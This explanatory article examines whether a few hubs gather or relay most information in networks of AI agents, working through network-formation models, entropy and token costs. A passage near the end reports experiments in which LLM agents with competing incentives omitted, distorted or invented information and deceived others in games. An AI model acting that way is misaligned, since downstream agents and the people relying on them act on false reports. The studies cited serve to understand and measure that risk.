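# The law of the few in networks of AI agents, and what complementary information does to it

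## The claim that a few well-connected agents inform all the others

The law of the few is the claim that a small minority of a network's members supplies, relays or sets off most of what spreads through it. The name comes from a popular book about fashions and crime waves, but the idea goes back to American studies of voters and shoppers in the 1940s and 1950s. It has recently gained a new application because software developers now run language models in groups. Each model, called an AI agent, works on a task over several steps and exchanges messages with the others. If a handful of agents hold or relay what all the others rely on, the group may cost less to run, but one faulty or hijacked agent may also do more damage.

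Theorists disagree about whether the claim is true. *The Law of the Few* (Galeotti and Goyal, 2010) models agents who pay for information and contacts, and a few of them end up gathering information for everyone. *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation* (Watts and Dodds, 2007) simulated the spread of choices and found that, under most conditions, influential people mattered only modestly more than average ones. *Self-organizing Networks of Information Gathering Cognitive Agents* (Alaa, Ahuja and van der Schaar, 2015) argued that the law fails when agents' information is complementary. Part of the disagreement is verbal, since "the law of the few" refers to several claims and "complementary" has more than one meaning.

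### From opinion leaders to superspreaders

In 1944 Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet published *The People's Choice*, a study of how voters make up their minds. It pointed to the influence of friends, neighbours and relatives, at a time when most scholars assumed that broadcasters influenced voters directly. According to Centola's *Influencers, Backfire Effects and the Power of the Periphery* (2020), media messages reached perhaps 5% of people, the "opinion leaders", who passed them on to everyone else. Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld developed the idea in *Personal Influence* (1955), based on interviews with women in Decatur, Illinois, and called it the two-step flow.

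The few were a sizeable minority in Decatur. Galeotti and Goyal's 2008 draft of *The Law of the Few* puts them at 20% of 800 women, with incomes and backgrounds much like everybody else's. (The published version keeps the 20% but gives the sample as 4,000.) Katz and Lazarsfeld meant people who influence others in their immediate surroundings, such as a sister-in-law or a well-informed colleague, and would have counted a television host as part of the media. In *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (1957), Katz reported that several further studies had largely corroborated the hypothesis while refining it a good deal.

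Malcolm Gladwell, a journalist, gave the idea its present name in *The Tipping Point* (2000), which describes ideas and products as spreading like viruses. The Los Angeles Times (2024), reviewing the sequel, lists the book's three rules as the law of the few, the "stickiness" of the message and the power of context. According to the first rule, a social epidemic depends heavily on three kinds of people with rare social gifts. Mavens, who collect knowledge and like to share it, provide the message. Connectors, who know a great many people in different circles, spread it. Salesmen persuade the unconvinced.

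This explanation rests on personality, so it is awkward to apply to AI agents. Ten copies of one language model differ only in their instructions, tools and positions in the network. Galeotti and Goyal ask whether the law can arise among identical individuals, a question that suits such agents better.

Gladwell returned to the subject in *Revenge of the Tipping Point* (2024) and narrowed the law to even fewer people. The Taipei Times (2024) describes one of the book's main examples, a British study of 36 people with COVID in which two people gave off 86% of all the virus particles detected. Gladwell calls this the "Law of the Very, Very, Very Few". Bookreporter's piece on the book describes another case, in which a relatively small number of unscrupulous doctors wrote a huge share of the prescriptions for a reformulated opioid painkiller. The book is also darker in mood, and Gladwell writes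 in its opening pages, reprinted in Hachette Australia's extract, that whoever knows where and when to push has real power.

The superspreader lacks the social gifts of the old powerful messenger, though the Los Angeles Times reviewer saw the superspreader as a variation on that figure. Someone can shed most of the virus in a sample without charm or a wide acquaintance, and a count of particles does not show how many people anyone infected. The sequel also introduces the "Magic Third", the idea that a minority can change a group once it makes up roughly 30% of it. The Taipei Times reviewer could not reconcile this with a law about two people in 36, and wondered whether different epidemics behave differently. That suspicion is fair, because a superspreader is someone who emits a lot of virus, while changing the habits of a boardroom depends on how many others have already changed.

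### Three claims under one name

In one version of the law, about production, a few agents obtain the information that the rest use. In another, about relaying, a few agents pass on most of the information that circulates, whoever found it. In the last, a few agents set off the large cascades, which are chains of adoption in which each agent acts because agents it is linked to have acted.

Katz and Lazarsfeld's opinion leaders both gathered information and passed it on, since they followed the media closely and then talked to others. Gladwell's discussion of starting epidemics is about cascades. Galeotti and Goyal define the law as most people getting most of their information from a very small subset, which can include producers, who obtain information themselves, and connectors, who pass on what others have gathered and gather little or nothing. This is a stricter sense of "connector" than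 Gladwell's. Their 2008 draft describes an outcome in which one individual acquires all the information and a single connector communicates it to everyone else.

A small example shows that either claim can hold without the other. Ten AI agents must each learn what is in ten documents, and an eleventh agent coordinates them. Each of the ten reads one document and sends its notes to the coordinator, which forwards everything to everyone. Each reader produces a tenth of the notes, so the first claim fails. The relaying claim holds, because no note reaches another reader except through the coordinator. Now suppose there is no coordinator and the ten agents are arranged in a line. The first reads all ten documents and hands its notes to the second, which hands them to the third, and so on to the tenth. The first claim now holds, because one agent produces everything, but the relaying claim fails,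 because eight agents share the relaying.

An agent's ability to start cascades varies independently of how much information it supplies or relays. Suppose the coordinator is back and forwards every proposal for a common file format, and each reader adopts the first one to arrive. Any of the ten agents can then set off a cascade that reaches the whole group. If the readers instead ignore every proposal except those from agent 4, that agent starts every cascade, though it still supplies only a tenth of the notes and relays none. Watts and Dodds raise the same difficulty about people. They accept as well documented that some individuals sway their immediate circle more than others do, but say it does not follow that those individuals direct opinion across a whole community.

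### What a network of AI agents is

Developers connect AI agents in several ways. In one common design, a coordinator splits a task, assigns the parts to worker agents and merges the results. In another, often called debate, several peer agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. Agents with different owners can also meet on a shared platform, where they post and reply as people do on a forum, and where ranking software may determine which posts an agent sees.

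A link from agent A to agent B exists when A's output can enter B's context, the text that B's model receives before writing its next step. The developer usually fixes the links beforehand when agents work under a coordinator or debate each other. On a platform, links form as agents follow, search for or come across one another's posts, and some last for only a single reading. An agent's degree is the number of other agents it is directly linked to, and a hub is an agent with far more links than average.

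Much of the theory depends on links having a cost. In Galeotti and Goyal's model, the agent that forms a link pays for it and both sides then share what they know, as when one person pays for a telephone call. Alaa and colleagues had phones, sensors and rescue robots in mind, and let the cost stand for money, energy or delay. Between language-model agents, the main cost is tokens, the word fragments that models read and write and that providers commonly charge for. The sender pays for the tokens in a message, and so does every agent that reads it.

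Suppose that 100 agents each write a 500-token message. If every agent reads all the others' messages, the group reads 100 × 99 × 500 tokens, or 4.95 million, in a single round. If one agent instead acts as a hub, reading the other 99 messages and sending each of the other agents a 500-token digest, the total falls to 99,000, a fiftieth as much. But the other agents must wait while the hub reads and writes. The hub must also fit 49,500 tokens of messages in its context alongside its own instructions, and models tend to overlook details in long contexts.

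A hub saves reading only because it condenses the messages into a digest. If it forwarded them all in full, each agent would still have to read 99 messages. So the case for a hub depends on whether it can condense 99 messages to the length of one without losing what the others need, and that depends on how much the messages overlap.

### How much two agents know together

Alaa and colleagues measure what an agent holds by its entropy, a quantity from information theory. Entropy is the uncertainty that learning a piece of information removes, on average, and its unit is the bit. When all the possibilities are equally likely and their number is a power of two, it equals the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find the right one. A toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A code of four binary digits, with all 16 combinations equally likely, has 4. A coin that lands heads nine times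 in ten yields only about 0.47 bits per toss, because the result is seldom news. In general

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over the possible values x and p(x) is the probability of each. Length is no guide to entropy: a message of 500 tokens that its reader could have predicted contains next to none.

Joint entropy, H(X, Y), is the same measure applied to two pieces of information together. If two agents hold the same 4-bit code, each has 4 bits and their joint entropy is also 4 bits, so their information is redundant. If their codes are drawn independently, the joint entropy is 8 bits and their information does not overlap. If the codes share their first two digits and the rest are drawn independently, the joint entropy is 6 bits. The overlap is called mutual information. It equals the sum of the separate entropies minus the joint entropy, which in the last example is 4 +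 4 − 6 = 2 bits.

Alaa and colleagues call information complementary when it does not overlap. Economists usually reserve the word for pieces of information that are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Joint entropy cannot capture that extra value, because it never exceeds the sum of the separate entropies.

An example of the stronger kind uses a secret code, 1011, and a random code, 0110, which serves as a mask. Combining them by exclusive-or, which gives 1 where two digits differ and 0 where they match, produces 1101. One agent gets the mask and another gets the result. The first learns nothing about the secret, because the mask was chosen independently of it. The second also learns nothing about it, because every possible secret would have produced 1101 under some mask, and all masks were equally likely. But if the two agents combine their codes by exclusive-or,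 the mask cancels out and they recover 1011.

| What the two agents hold | The question | Entropy of both pieces together | What one agent knows of the answer | What both know of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same 4-bit code | What is the code? | 4 bits | 4 bits | 4 bits |
| Two independent 4-bit codes | What are the two codes? | 8 bits | 4 bits | 8 bits |
| A random mask, and the secret combined with it | What is the secret? | 8 bits | 0 bits | 4 bits |

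The second and third rows have the same joint entropy, and they differ only when someone asks a particular question. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) works through the one-digit case, with two experts and someone who must estimate the answer from their reports. Either expert's digit alone has a value of zero, but the two together have a value of one quarter, which is the entire squared error of guessing one half. If both experts hold the same digit, and that digit is the answer, the second expert adds nothing to the first.

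*Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) defines substitutes and complements relative to a particular decision. The value of a piece of information is how much it improves, on average, the result of the best decision one can make. Two pieces are substitutes if each is worth less once one has the other, and complements if each is worth more. A commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella can look at a barometer or at the clouds, and gains less from the second after checking the first. Dew point and temperature are complements. Each alone is only loosely related to rain, but when the two are close together, the air is humid and rain is likely.

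The same pieces of information can therefore be complementary for one task and not for another. Suppose two agents each hold half of an eight-digit binary key and have one attempt at a lock. A guess made without either half has a 1 in 256 chance of success. One half raises the chance to 1 in 16, a gain of about 6 percentage points, and both halves make success certain. The halves are strongly complementary for this task because having both adds far more than twice the gain from having one. If the agents are instead paid for each correct digit, the two halves together are worth exactly the sum of what each is worth alone.

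When the hub summarizes messages in its digest, redundant messages lose little, and non-overlapping ones lose roughly in proportion to what the hub leaves out. Strongly complementary messages can lose everything. For example, a hub that received the masked secret without its mask would see four seemingly random digits, and could reasonably drop them to save space.

### Matching others is a different matter

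Economists also call actions complementary when an agent gains by doing what others do. Two programming agents gain by writing files in the same format, even if neither has any information the other lacks. The agents with the mask and the masked secret need each other's information but have no reason to act alike.

Watts and Dodds study matching choices of this kind. In their simulations, an individual is more likely to adopt an option when a larger share of others have adopted it, and they give conformity and coordination among the reasons. They also include learning from others, so the two kinds of complementarity can occur together. The difference is clearest at a hub. Centola argues that well-connected people spread familiar information efficiently, because a single contact is enough to pass it on. People usually adopt a risky or unfamiliar practice only after several contacts support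 it. A manager with hundreds of professional contacts hears of such a practice early, when almost none of them have adopted it, and may be among the last to take it up.

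## A model in which a few agents gather information for everyone

Galeotti and Goyal begin with a group of identical agents. Each can gather information itself, or pay for a link to another agent and use what that agent has gathered. If links are cheap enough, a few agents end up doing all the gathering while the rest link to them, even though nobody assigns these roles. This result is about who gathers information, and it changes a good deal once agents can also pass on what they have heard.

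### What each agent chooses

Each of n agents decides how much information to gather, written x, and which other agents to link to. They all decide at once. A link lets both agents use what the other has gathered, but only the agent that forms it pays. The payoff of agent i is

f(xᵢ + Σ xⱼ) − c·xᵢ − k·ηᵢ,

where the sum runs over i's neighbours, c is the cost of gathering one unit, k is the cost of a link and ηᵢ is the number of links that i pays for. The function f turns information into value. It always rises, but each further unit adds less. Galeotti and Goyal give the example of shopping around, where the tenth price quote is likely to improve on the best so far by less than the second did. An AI agent running web searches on a question would face something similar.

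Because f depends only on the total, a unit of information from a neighbour is as useful to an agent as a unit it gathers itself. Galeotti and Goyal left complementary information for later work, and Alaa and colleagues studied a version of it.

An agent without links gathers information until its marginal value equals its marginal cost, which happens at the amount ŷ where f′(ŷ) = c. If f(y) = ln(1 + y) and c = 1/2, then f′(y) = 1/(1 + y), which equals 1/2 when y = 1, so ŷ is one unit. That unit is worth ln 2, or about 0.69, and costs 0.5, so the agent's net benefit is 0.19. If a link costs 0.1, an agent that links to someone who already has the unit gets a net benefit of 0.59.

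### Why the producers are few

An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. It is strict if every such change would make that agent worse off. When a link costs more than gathering ŷ oneself, the only equilibrium has no links, and every agent gathers ŷ. The interesting case is when a link costs less.

In any equilibrium, every agent has access to at least ŷ, because an agent with less would gain by gathering more. An agent that gathers anything, called a producer, has access to exactly ŷ, because with more it would cut back. Suppose that agent A forms a link to agent B and would be worse off without it. The link must then cost less than gathering B's information would. All agents face the same costs, so any other producer without a link to B would also gain by forming one. The producers must therefore all be linked to one another. Each producer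 then has access to everything gathered, so the group gathers exactly ŷ in total. Agents that gather nothing also need ŷ, and can get it only by linking to every producer. The result is a core-periphery network with the producers as hubs.

The same reasoning limits the number of hubs. A hub that supplied less than k/c units would not be worth linking to. In the worked case k/c is 0.2, so each hub must supply more than 0.2 units, and together they supply one. There can be at most four hubs, whatever the size of the group. Producers therefore make up at most 40% of a group of ten agents and 0.04% of a group of ten thousand.

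"Few" means few compared with a large group, and the maximum number of hubs depends on the link cost. At a link cost above 0.25, there can be only one hub. At 0.01, there can be up to 49, so in a group of ten every agent could be a producer. A developer running ten agents with a very low link cost therefore can't rely on this model to predict specialization.

Some equilibria that are not strict break the pattern even when links cost more. Ten agents could split into two groups of five, with everyone in a group linked and each agent gathering 0.2 units. All ten would then be producers, and none would gain by changing its choice. But this is an equilibrium only because a link costs exactly as much as gathering 0.2 units, which is 0.1. If links cost 0.09, an agent would do better to link to someone in the other group and stop gathering. If they cost 0.11, an agent paying for a link would drop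 it and gather more. Galeotti and Goyal prove that every exception depends on an equality of this sort, so they concentrate on strict equilibria.

The limit on producers also holds in a model with one-way links and two kinds of content, such as left- and right-leaning news. In *A Model of Polarization on Social Media*, Allmis and Merlino (2023) found that making links easier to form helps such a group up to a point. When following others becomes very easy, moderate contributors stop producing and follow extreme sources instead, which lowers welfare. A platform for AI agents could have the same problem if it made following almost effortless.

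### Too little information for the group

A hub stops gathering when another unit is no longer worthwhile for the hub itself, ignoring that unit's value to everyone else. The best total for the group satisfies n·f′(y) = c, which in the worked case gives y = 2n − 1. That is 19 units for ten agents and 19,999 for ten thousand, but the total in every strict equilibrium is one unit.

The table compares four arrangements of ten agents when a link costs 0.1. Only the two middle ones are equilibria.

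| Arrangement | Units gathered | Links | Sum of payoffs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No links, each agent gathers one unit | 10 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Four hubs gather 0.25 units each | 1 | 30 | 3.4 |
| One hub gathers one unit | 1 | 9 | 5.5 |
| One hub gathers 19 units | 19 | 9 | 19.6 |

A single hub is the best equilibrium because it needs the fewest links, but it achieves little more than a quarter of what is possible. To reach the last row, the hub would have to spend 9.5 on information worth about 3 to it, which no self-interested agent would do. A developer who owns all ten agents can instruct one to do it and bear the cost, so the shortfall is a greater worry when agents have different owners.

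Agents may also form too few links. If a link cost between 0.5 and about 2.06, ten agents would stay isolated, even though a single well-informed hub would serve them better.

Both problems disappear when agents need only one item of information and gain nothing from a second, a case Galeotti and Goyal consider in their 2008 draft. If linking to another agent takes less effort than finding the item, one agent finds it, the others link to that agent, and the outcome is the best possible. This model would suit ten AI agents that all need the same figure from the same document, but not an open-ended literature search.

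Goyal (2018), in *Heterogeneity and Networks*, points out that a lone hub can earn much less than the agents that rely on it. In the worked example, the hub's net payoff is 0.19 and each other agent's is 0.59. Hubs can earn more than the other agents when there are several of them. If four hubs supply 0.25 units of information each, an agent on the periphery pays for four links and has a net payoff of 0.29, while a hub that pays for no links has 0.57.

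### A slight cost advantage picks the hub

The argument so far leaves open which agents become hubs. Galeotti and Goyal's Proposition 3 answers this for the case where one agent can gather information at a slightly lower cost than the rest. Suppose its cost per unit is 0.48 and everyone else's is still 0.50. On its own it would gather 1.08 units, while each of the others would gather 1. In every strict equilibrium, this agent is then the only hub.

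To see why, suppose another producer, B, also attracted a link. If one agent found B worth linking to, all of them would, so B would have access to everything the group gathers. That total must be 1.08 units, because the low-cost agent gathers until it has access to that much. But B has the ordinary cost and would have stopped gathering at 1 unit, so nobody links to B.

Two strict equilibria remain. In one, the low-cost agent gathers all 1.08 units and the others gather nothing. In the other, for a group of ten, it gathers 0.99 units and each of the others gathers about 0.01. A 4% difference in cost is enough to divide otherwise identical agents into one that gathers most or all of the information and nine that rely on it. The same division occurs if one agent instead values information slightly more than the others do.

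Ten copies of one language model could differ in this way. One might have a cached copy of a database, a cheaper search contract or a higher rate limit. If the agents chose their own sources to save money, then going by the network model, they would converge on that one. It need not be more accurate than the others, because every unit of information in the network model is equally good. The cheaper tool raises the group's total information by only 8%.

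The proposition describes where the agents end up but not how they get there. In the model, all agents choose once, at the same time, knowing the costs. Galeotti and Goyal suggest further work on how agents revise their choices over time.

### When information travels further than one link

Until now, an agent could use only what its neighbours had gathered themselves. In Proposition 5, information can pass through any number of agents without loss. If a link costs less than gathering ŷ alone, a set of choices is an equilibrium if and only if the group gathers ŷ in total, exactly one path connects any two agents, and every link brings the agent that formed it at least k/c units it would otherwise lack. An agent that has gathered nothing can now be worth linking to because it passes on information from others.

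Connectors arise in one of Galeotti and Goyal's examples, where seven of eight agents each gather 1/7 of a unit and form a link to the eighth, which gathers nothing. At the costs used above, each of the seven spends about 0.07 on gathering and 0.1 on its link, and keeps 0.52. The central agent spends nothing and keeps the full 0.69. Because this agent relays all the information but the other seven gather it, the law of the few holds for relaying but not for production.

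An arrangement like this can have any number of producers. Among ten thousand agents, 9,999 could divide the work and the last could be the connector. With the same costs, a single hub could instead gather everything, or a connector could form its own links to a few producers. The model alone does not determine which of these arises.

Small cost differences again reduce the number of possible equilibria. If one agent is cheapest at gathering information and another is cheapest to reach, then in the only strict equilibrium the first does all the gathering and the second relays the information to everyone else. Among AI agents, the first might be the agent with a database subscription, and the second the coordinator that every other agent already reads.

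Information loss also favours connectors, and it is normal when AI agents pass on summaries. If even direct neighbours receive less than the full value of what an agent has gathered, hubs can no longer do all the gathering, because the agents relying on them would fall short of ŷ. For example, if each pass loses a tenth of the value, ten agents have an equilibrium in which nine gather about 0.13 units each and the centre gathers none. The outer agents link to the centre because it puts each of them only two steps from all the others.

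The connector in this model charges nothing for its position. Goyal also reviews a model of trade in which intermediaries set prices. If trade takes place and some intermediary lies on every path between the two sides, the intermediaries take the entire gain from the trade.

A core-periphery network is therefore poor evidence that its hubs gather information, because such a network can form even when no agent gathers any. In *Strategic Centrality and the Emergence of Core-Periphery Networks*, Arieli, Correia-da-Silva and colleagues (2026) studied agents that pay for links only to become well connected, and proved that every equilibrium, strict or not, has this shape. Anyone who finds hubs in a network of AI agents would still have to check where the information came from.

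### Who pays for a link, and who chooses it

The model's result weakens most when both agents must agree to a link and split its cost. A producer then has no reason to pay for a link to an agent that offers nothing. Proposition 7 shows that every agent must gather at least k/(2c), which is 0.1 units in the worked case. That minimum does not shrink as the group grows, so ten thousand agents gather at least 1,000 units in total, compared with one unit in the original model. Networks in which all agents gather the same amount and have the same number of links also become stable. For example, ten agents can each gather 0.2 units and keep four links, or each gather 0.1 units and link to everyone.

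Payments between agents can restore the hubs. In Proposition 8, agents on the periphery cover the whole cost of their links and pay the hubs a little extra, and a core-periphery network is again an equilibrium. Equal networks remain possible, and Galeotti and Goyal leave open which kind of network is more robust.

Which version fits AI agents depends on how they exchange information. An agent can read a post on a shared board without any further work from the writer, so the reader can form the link alone. Answering individual requests uses tokens every time, and an agent may decline a request from another owner's agent. If the agents share a developer, an agent will usually answer, however many tokens it takes, because the developer has instructed it to.

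*Local Public Goods with Weighted Link Formation* (Kinateder and Merlino, 2022) models agents that differ in how much information they want and can form partial links as well as full ones. When links are two-way, only the agents that want the most information can be in the core, but when links are one-way, agents that want less can be in it too. In one example with one-way links, two hubs gather 0.4 units each, and two agents that want more information read both hubs and add 0.2 units of their own that nobody else sees.

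The result is much weaker when developers fix the links in advance, as they often do, because making an agent the hub does not ensure that it will gather the information. Goyal compares the result with a model by Yann Bramoullé and Rachel Kranton in which agents choose only how much to gather. In a fixed star of ten agents, the centre can gather one unit for everyone in equilibrium. In another equilibrium, the nine outer agents gather one unit each and the centre gathers none. This takes nine times the work, but no agent can do better by changing its own choice alone.

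### When gathering becomes harder

In the basic model, each unit of information costs the same to gather. Each additional unit may instead cost more as an agent does more, for example because the agent approaches a rate limit or fills its context. Galeotti and Goyal model this case with lossless relaying and a cost equal to half the square of an agent's total effort, which includes both gathering and links. With four agents and k = 0.1, the hub of a star gathers 0.42 units and each of the others gathers 0.32. In this case, total information rises as the group grows and falls as links become more costly (Proposition 6).

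They conclude that sharp differences in roles still emerge in large groups, since the amount gathered by each outer agent tends to zero. This holds for individual agents, but their equations also imply that the outer agents together gather nearly all the information. With 1,000 agents, the hub gathers about 0.108 units and each of the others about 0.008, or roughly 8.25 in total. The hub gathers thirteen times as much as any other agent but supplies only 1.3% of the total. Under rising costs, the hub is therefore mainly a connector, and the law of the few does not hold for information gathering.

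How much each agent gathers also depends on who pays for the links. The 2008 draft includes a second equilibrium for the same four agents, in which the hub pays for all the links and gathers 0.12 units, while the others gather 0.42 each. On this account, a coordinator that bears the cost of every exchange would do the least research.

### Honest and self-interested agents

Galeotti and Goyal assume that no agent has a reason to mislead others or withhold what it knows. They consider this reasonable for informal talk among consumers. In the payoff formula, an agent benefits from what others gather and is unaffected by what they do with its own information, so a hub gains nothing by lying.

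AI agents may misreport information when they gain from doing so. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) simulated a cooperative pipeline in which one agent held privileged information and could raise its own payoff by misreporting it. These agents omitted, distorted or invented details, and later agents acted on the false reports while the cooperation appeared to succeed. Across their experiments on agents with competing incentives, warnings in the instructions were often not enough. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) also reports deception in a competitive game over shared resources, even when the agents had no explicit permission to lie.

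These experiments gave the agents a stake in what others believed, which the model excludes, so they do not show that a hub without such a stake would lie. But the model's most efficient equilibrium is vulnerable to a hub that lies, because the other agents have gathered no information to check its reports against.

Repeated dealings might discipline a dishonest hub, but the model doesn't cover them because everyone in it chooses only once. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, found that communication helped honest agents repair their reputations but also gave a deceptive agent a credible excuse to keep exploiting others.

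The model also assumes that agents leave work to others whenever they gain by it, but language models vary in this respect. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had groups of seven agents play 15 rounds of a game in which each received 20 tokens and could put some into a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally, so when all seven agents shared a pool, each got back only about 0.23 of every token it contributed. The share of free riders, defined as agents that gave five tokens or fewer, was zero for GPT-4o and three other conventional models, and ranged from zero to 69% among models trained to reason at length. These models are now old, and the agents could also reward or punish one another, so the percentages are a weak guide to current systems. They do show that self-interest needs to be measured in each model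 before the theory is applied to it.

Agents that gather more than self-interest requires would duplicate some work, but if they shared what they found, they might also bring the group closer to the 19 units that would serve it best. Letting agents watch one another may have the opposite effect. Across six games, *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) found that more information about other agents was associated with lower welfare wherever individuals could gain at the group's expense, because the selfish behaviour spread.

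## Why the result can fail when agents hold different pieces

In Galeotti and Goyal's model, information is a single quantity that adds up. AI agents that read different documents may not fit this model, because two of them might find the same facts or different ones. Alaa and colleagues built a model in which such overlap matters. They concluded that one agent gathers everything when information is redundant, and that the law of the few fails when pieces do not overlap. The first result is solid, but the second holds only in a limited sense. When pieces do not overlap, any number of agents may gather information, from one to all of them, and a slight difference in costs brings the number back to one.

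### A payoff based on joint entropy

Each agent chooses how much information to gather and which other agents to link to. Its payoff is

f(H) − c·xᵢ − k·ηᵢ,

where H is the joint entropy of all the information the agent can reach. The rest of the formula is Galeotti and Goyal's, with c for the cost of gathering one unit and k for the cost of a link, except that xᵢ is now an entropy. Alaa and colleagues use c and k the other way round, so the condition they write as c < kH̄ is the same as k < cŷ, where ŷ is still the amount an isolated agent would gather.

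As in Galeotti and Goyal's version with relaying, an agent that links to one member of a connected group receives everything the group holds.

Agents decide how much information to gather, but not how much it overlaps with what others gather. Alaa and colleagues give the example of sensors spread over an area. Each sensor can measure more or less finely, but two sensors close together will pick up much the same thing however finely they measure. The model also assumes that every agent knows about these overlaps before it forms a link. An AI agent would often have to read a message to find out whether it repeats something.

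Alaa and colleagues analyse the two extremes. If the agents' information is fully redundant, their joint entropy equals the largest of their separate entropies, so three agents that have gathered 3, 5 and 2 bits hold 5 bits together. If none of it overlaps, the entropies add up and the same agents hold 10 bits.

### One producer, or any number

If a link costs less than gathering ŷ alone and information is fully redundant, exactly one agent gathers information in every equilibrium (Theorem 7). That agent gathers ŷ, and each of the others pays for one link. This is because an agent that has gathered less than another adds nothing to the total, so it saves money by stopping. If two agents have gathered equal amounts, either can stop without losing anything.

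If entropies add up, the conditions for an equilibrium (Theorem 6) are almost the same as in Galeotti and Goyal's Proposition 5, which covers relaying. The group must gather ŷ in total, but any number of agents can share the work. With the values from the earlier worked example (f(y) = ln(1 + y), c = 1/2 and k = 0.1), ŷ is one unit. One of ten agents could gather it all while the other nine link to that agent, or all ten could gather 0.1 units each, with nine of them linking to the tenth. In the second case, each link costs 0.1 and brings 0.9 units, which would cost 0.45 to gather.

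Corollary 3 shows that as the number of agents grows, the largest share of producers in any equilibrium tends to zero if information is fully redundant and to one if nothing overlaps. To prove the second limit, Alaa and colleagues need only one equilibrium for each group size, with the share of producers approaching one, and they use the star in which everyone gathers the same amount. Without overlap, an equilibrium with a single producer also exists at every group size, so the law of the few may still hold but is no longer guaranteed.

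The group gains nothing in total when all ten agents gather instead of one. It collects one unit either way, and the ten net payoffs add up to 5.5, though they are distributed differently. When one agent gathers alone, its net payoff is 0.19 and each agent linked to it gets 0.59. When all ten gather, the agent at the centre gets 0.64 and the others get 0.54 each.

If a link costs more than gathering ŷ alone, no network forms and every agent is a producer, however much their information overlaps (Corollary 2). A group of ten then holds ten different units that nobody brings together if nothing overlaps, or the same unit ten times if everything does. So finding that every AI agent in a group did its own research would not show that their information was different, because links might simply cost too much.

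### The difference that relaying makes

Proposition 5 and Theorem 6 allow any number of producers and differ only in how they test whether a link is worth its cost. Galeotti and Goyal count the information an agent would lose by dropping that link. Alaa and colleagues count everything the other agents have gathered, which overstates the link's value when an agent pays for several links. However much an agent receives through its other links, it would not pay 0.1 for a link that brings it only 0.05 units, because it could gather that amount itself for 0.025.

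The rule for combining information is also the same, as Alaa and colleagues acknowledge, although they call such information complementary and Galeotti and Goyal call it perfectly substitutable. "Substitutable" fits the usual economic definition better. In the worked example, half a unit is worth 0.41 by itself, but two non-overlapping halves are worth only 0.69 together, so having one half makes the other less valuable.

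Relaying therefore explains the contrast with Galeotti and Goyal's main theorem, in which producers are few. The table gives the possible numbers of producers among ten identical agents at the costs above. For non-overlapping information without relaying, it counts only strict equilibria.

| How information combines | Agents use only what their neighbours gathered | Information travels along any path |
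| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully redundant | One | One |
| No overlap | One to four | One to ten |

Alaa and colleagues did not analyse redundant information without relaying, but a similar argument applies, because any second producer would do better to link to the first and stop gathering. When information does not overlap, relaying removes the limit of four because an agent can then be worth linking to even if it gathers little itself.

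### Small differences and small overlaps

The equilibrium in which all ten agents gather is not strict, because each outer agent could move its link from the centre to another outer agent and still receive everything, with the same payoff. This is no reason to expect a single producer, since agents linked to a lone producer can also move their links without loss. With these costs and free relaying, ten identical agents have no strict equilibrium.

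Cost differences are a better guide to who produces, as they were in Galeotti and Goyal's model. If one agent again has a cost of 0.48 per unit while the others have a cost of 0.50, it brings the total to 1.08 units. Relaying gives everyone all of it, which is more than the others would gather at their higher cost, so they gather nothing. The low-cost agent is then the only producer in every equilibrium, strict or not.

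A little overlap has the same effect. In a case between the two extremes, 5% of what each agent gathers is common ground that all agents cover in the same order, and the other 95% is unique to that agent. A further unit from the leader, the agent that has gathered the most, adds a full unit to the group's total, but one from any other agent adds only 0.95 because the leader has already covered the common part. The leader stops when a unit that adds its full size is only just worth gathering. A unit that adds only 0.95 is then not worth gathering, so the others gather nothing. Two agents cannot share the lead either. If they were tied, a further unit from either would add a full unit, while the last amount each gathered added only 95% of its size. So if neither wants to gather more, that last amount was not worth gathering.

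Many agents are more likely to gather information when each has easier access to something different. Suppose ten agents need information on ten topics and value each topic separately. Each finds one topic slightly easier to gather than the others do, perhaps because it holds the login for the relevant database. By the same reasoning as before, each topic has one producer, but the producer is different for each topic. The law of the few then holds for each topic but not for the group. The work also spreads when each further unit of information is harder to gather than the last, as in one version of Galeotti and Goyal's model. Both conditions are common among AI agents, so shared production deserves attention. But neither condition follows merely from agents holding pieces that don't overlap.

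### Who passes the information on

In the star where all ten agents gather, the law of the few fails for production but holds for relaying, because the centre relays everything it does not supply. The law can also fail for both, because the conditions of Theorem 6 do not require a star. The ten agents could form a line, with each gathering 0.1 units and paying for the link towards the middle. An agent at the end gets 0.9 units through its link. The middle link brings the agent that pays for it 0.5 units, which would cost 0.25 to gather, so it is also worth its price of 0.1. In this equilibrium, the eight agents between the ends share the relaying.

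Alaa and colleagues have firmer results on relaying for agents that start with fixed information and choose only their links. This model would suit AI agents whose developer has given each of them its own documents. If all links cost the same, every connected group in a strict equilibrium is a star whose centre forms all the links (Theorem 3). An agent that links to a neighbour with other links could get the same information by linking to someone that neighbour reaches, so it strictly prefers its choice only if the neighbour has no other links. The centre keeps a link only if the neighbour knows enough that the rest of the group does not.

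When some agents cost more to reach than others, relaying can again be spread across many agents. The network with the lowest total cost is a star around the agent that costs least to reach. But if each agent's own information is worth more than the cost of reaching it, a line is also an equilibrium. The agents are ordered by cost, and each bears the cost of linking to the next. An agent that linked to one further along instead would get the same information at a higher cost. The line is the most wasteful equilibrium, and Alaa and colleagues prove that redundancy makes it worse relative to the best outcome (Theorem 5), because links cost as much as before but bring less valuable information.

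Overlap also affects whether the agents connect at all. In one of Alaa and colleagues' examples, three agents hold 5, 4 and 4 bits, and f(H) = log(1 + H), taken here as the natural logarithm. If the two 4-bit agents hold the same information, all three agents connect when a link costs less than 0.69, and none do when it costs more. If nothing overlaps, they are certain to connect only below 0.44 and certain to stay apart only above 1.03. At a cost of 0.70 without overlap, isolated agents would stay isolated because the benefit of linking to any one partner is less than the cost. Agents already connected through the 5-bit agent would stay connected because each link would bring in two agents' information.

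### Pieces that are worthless apart

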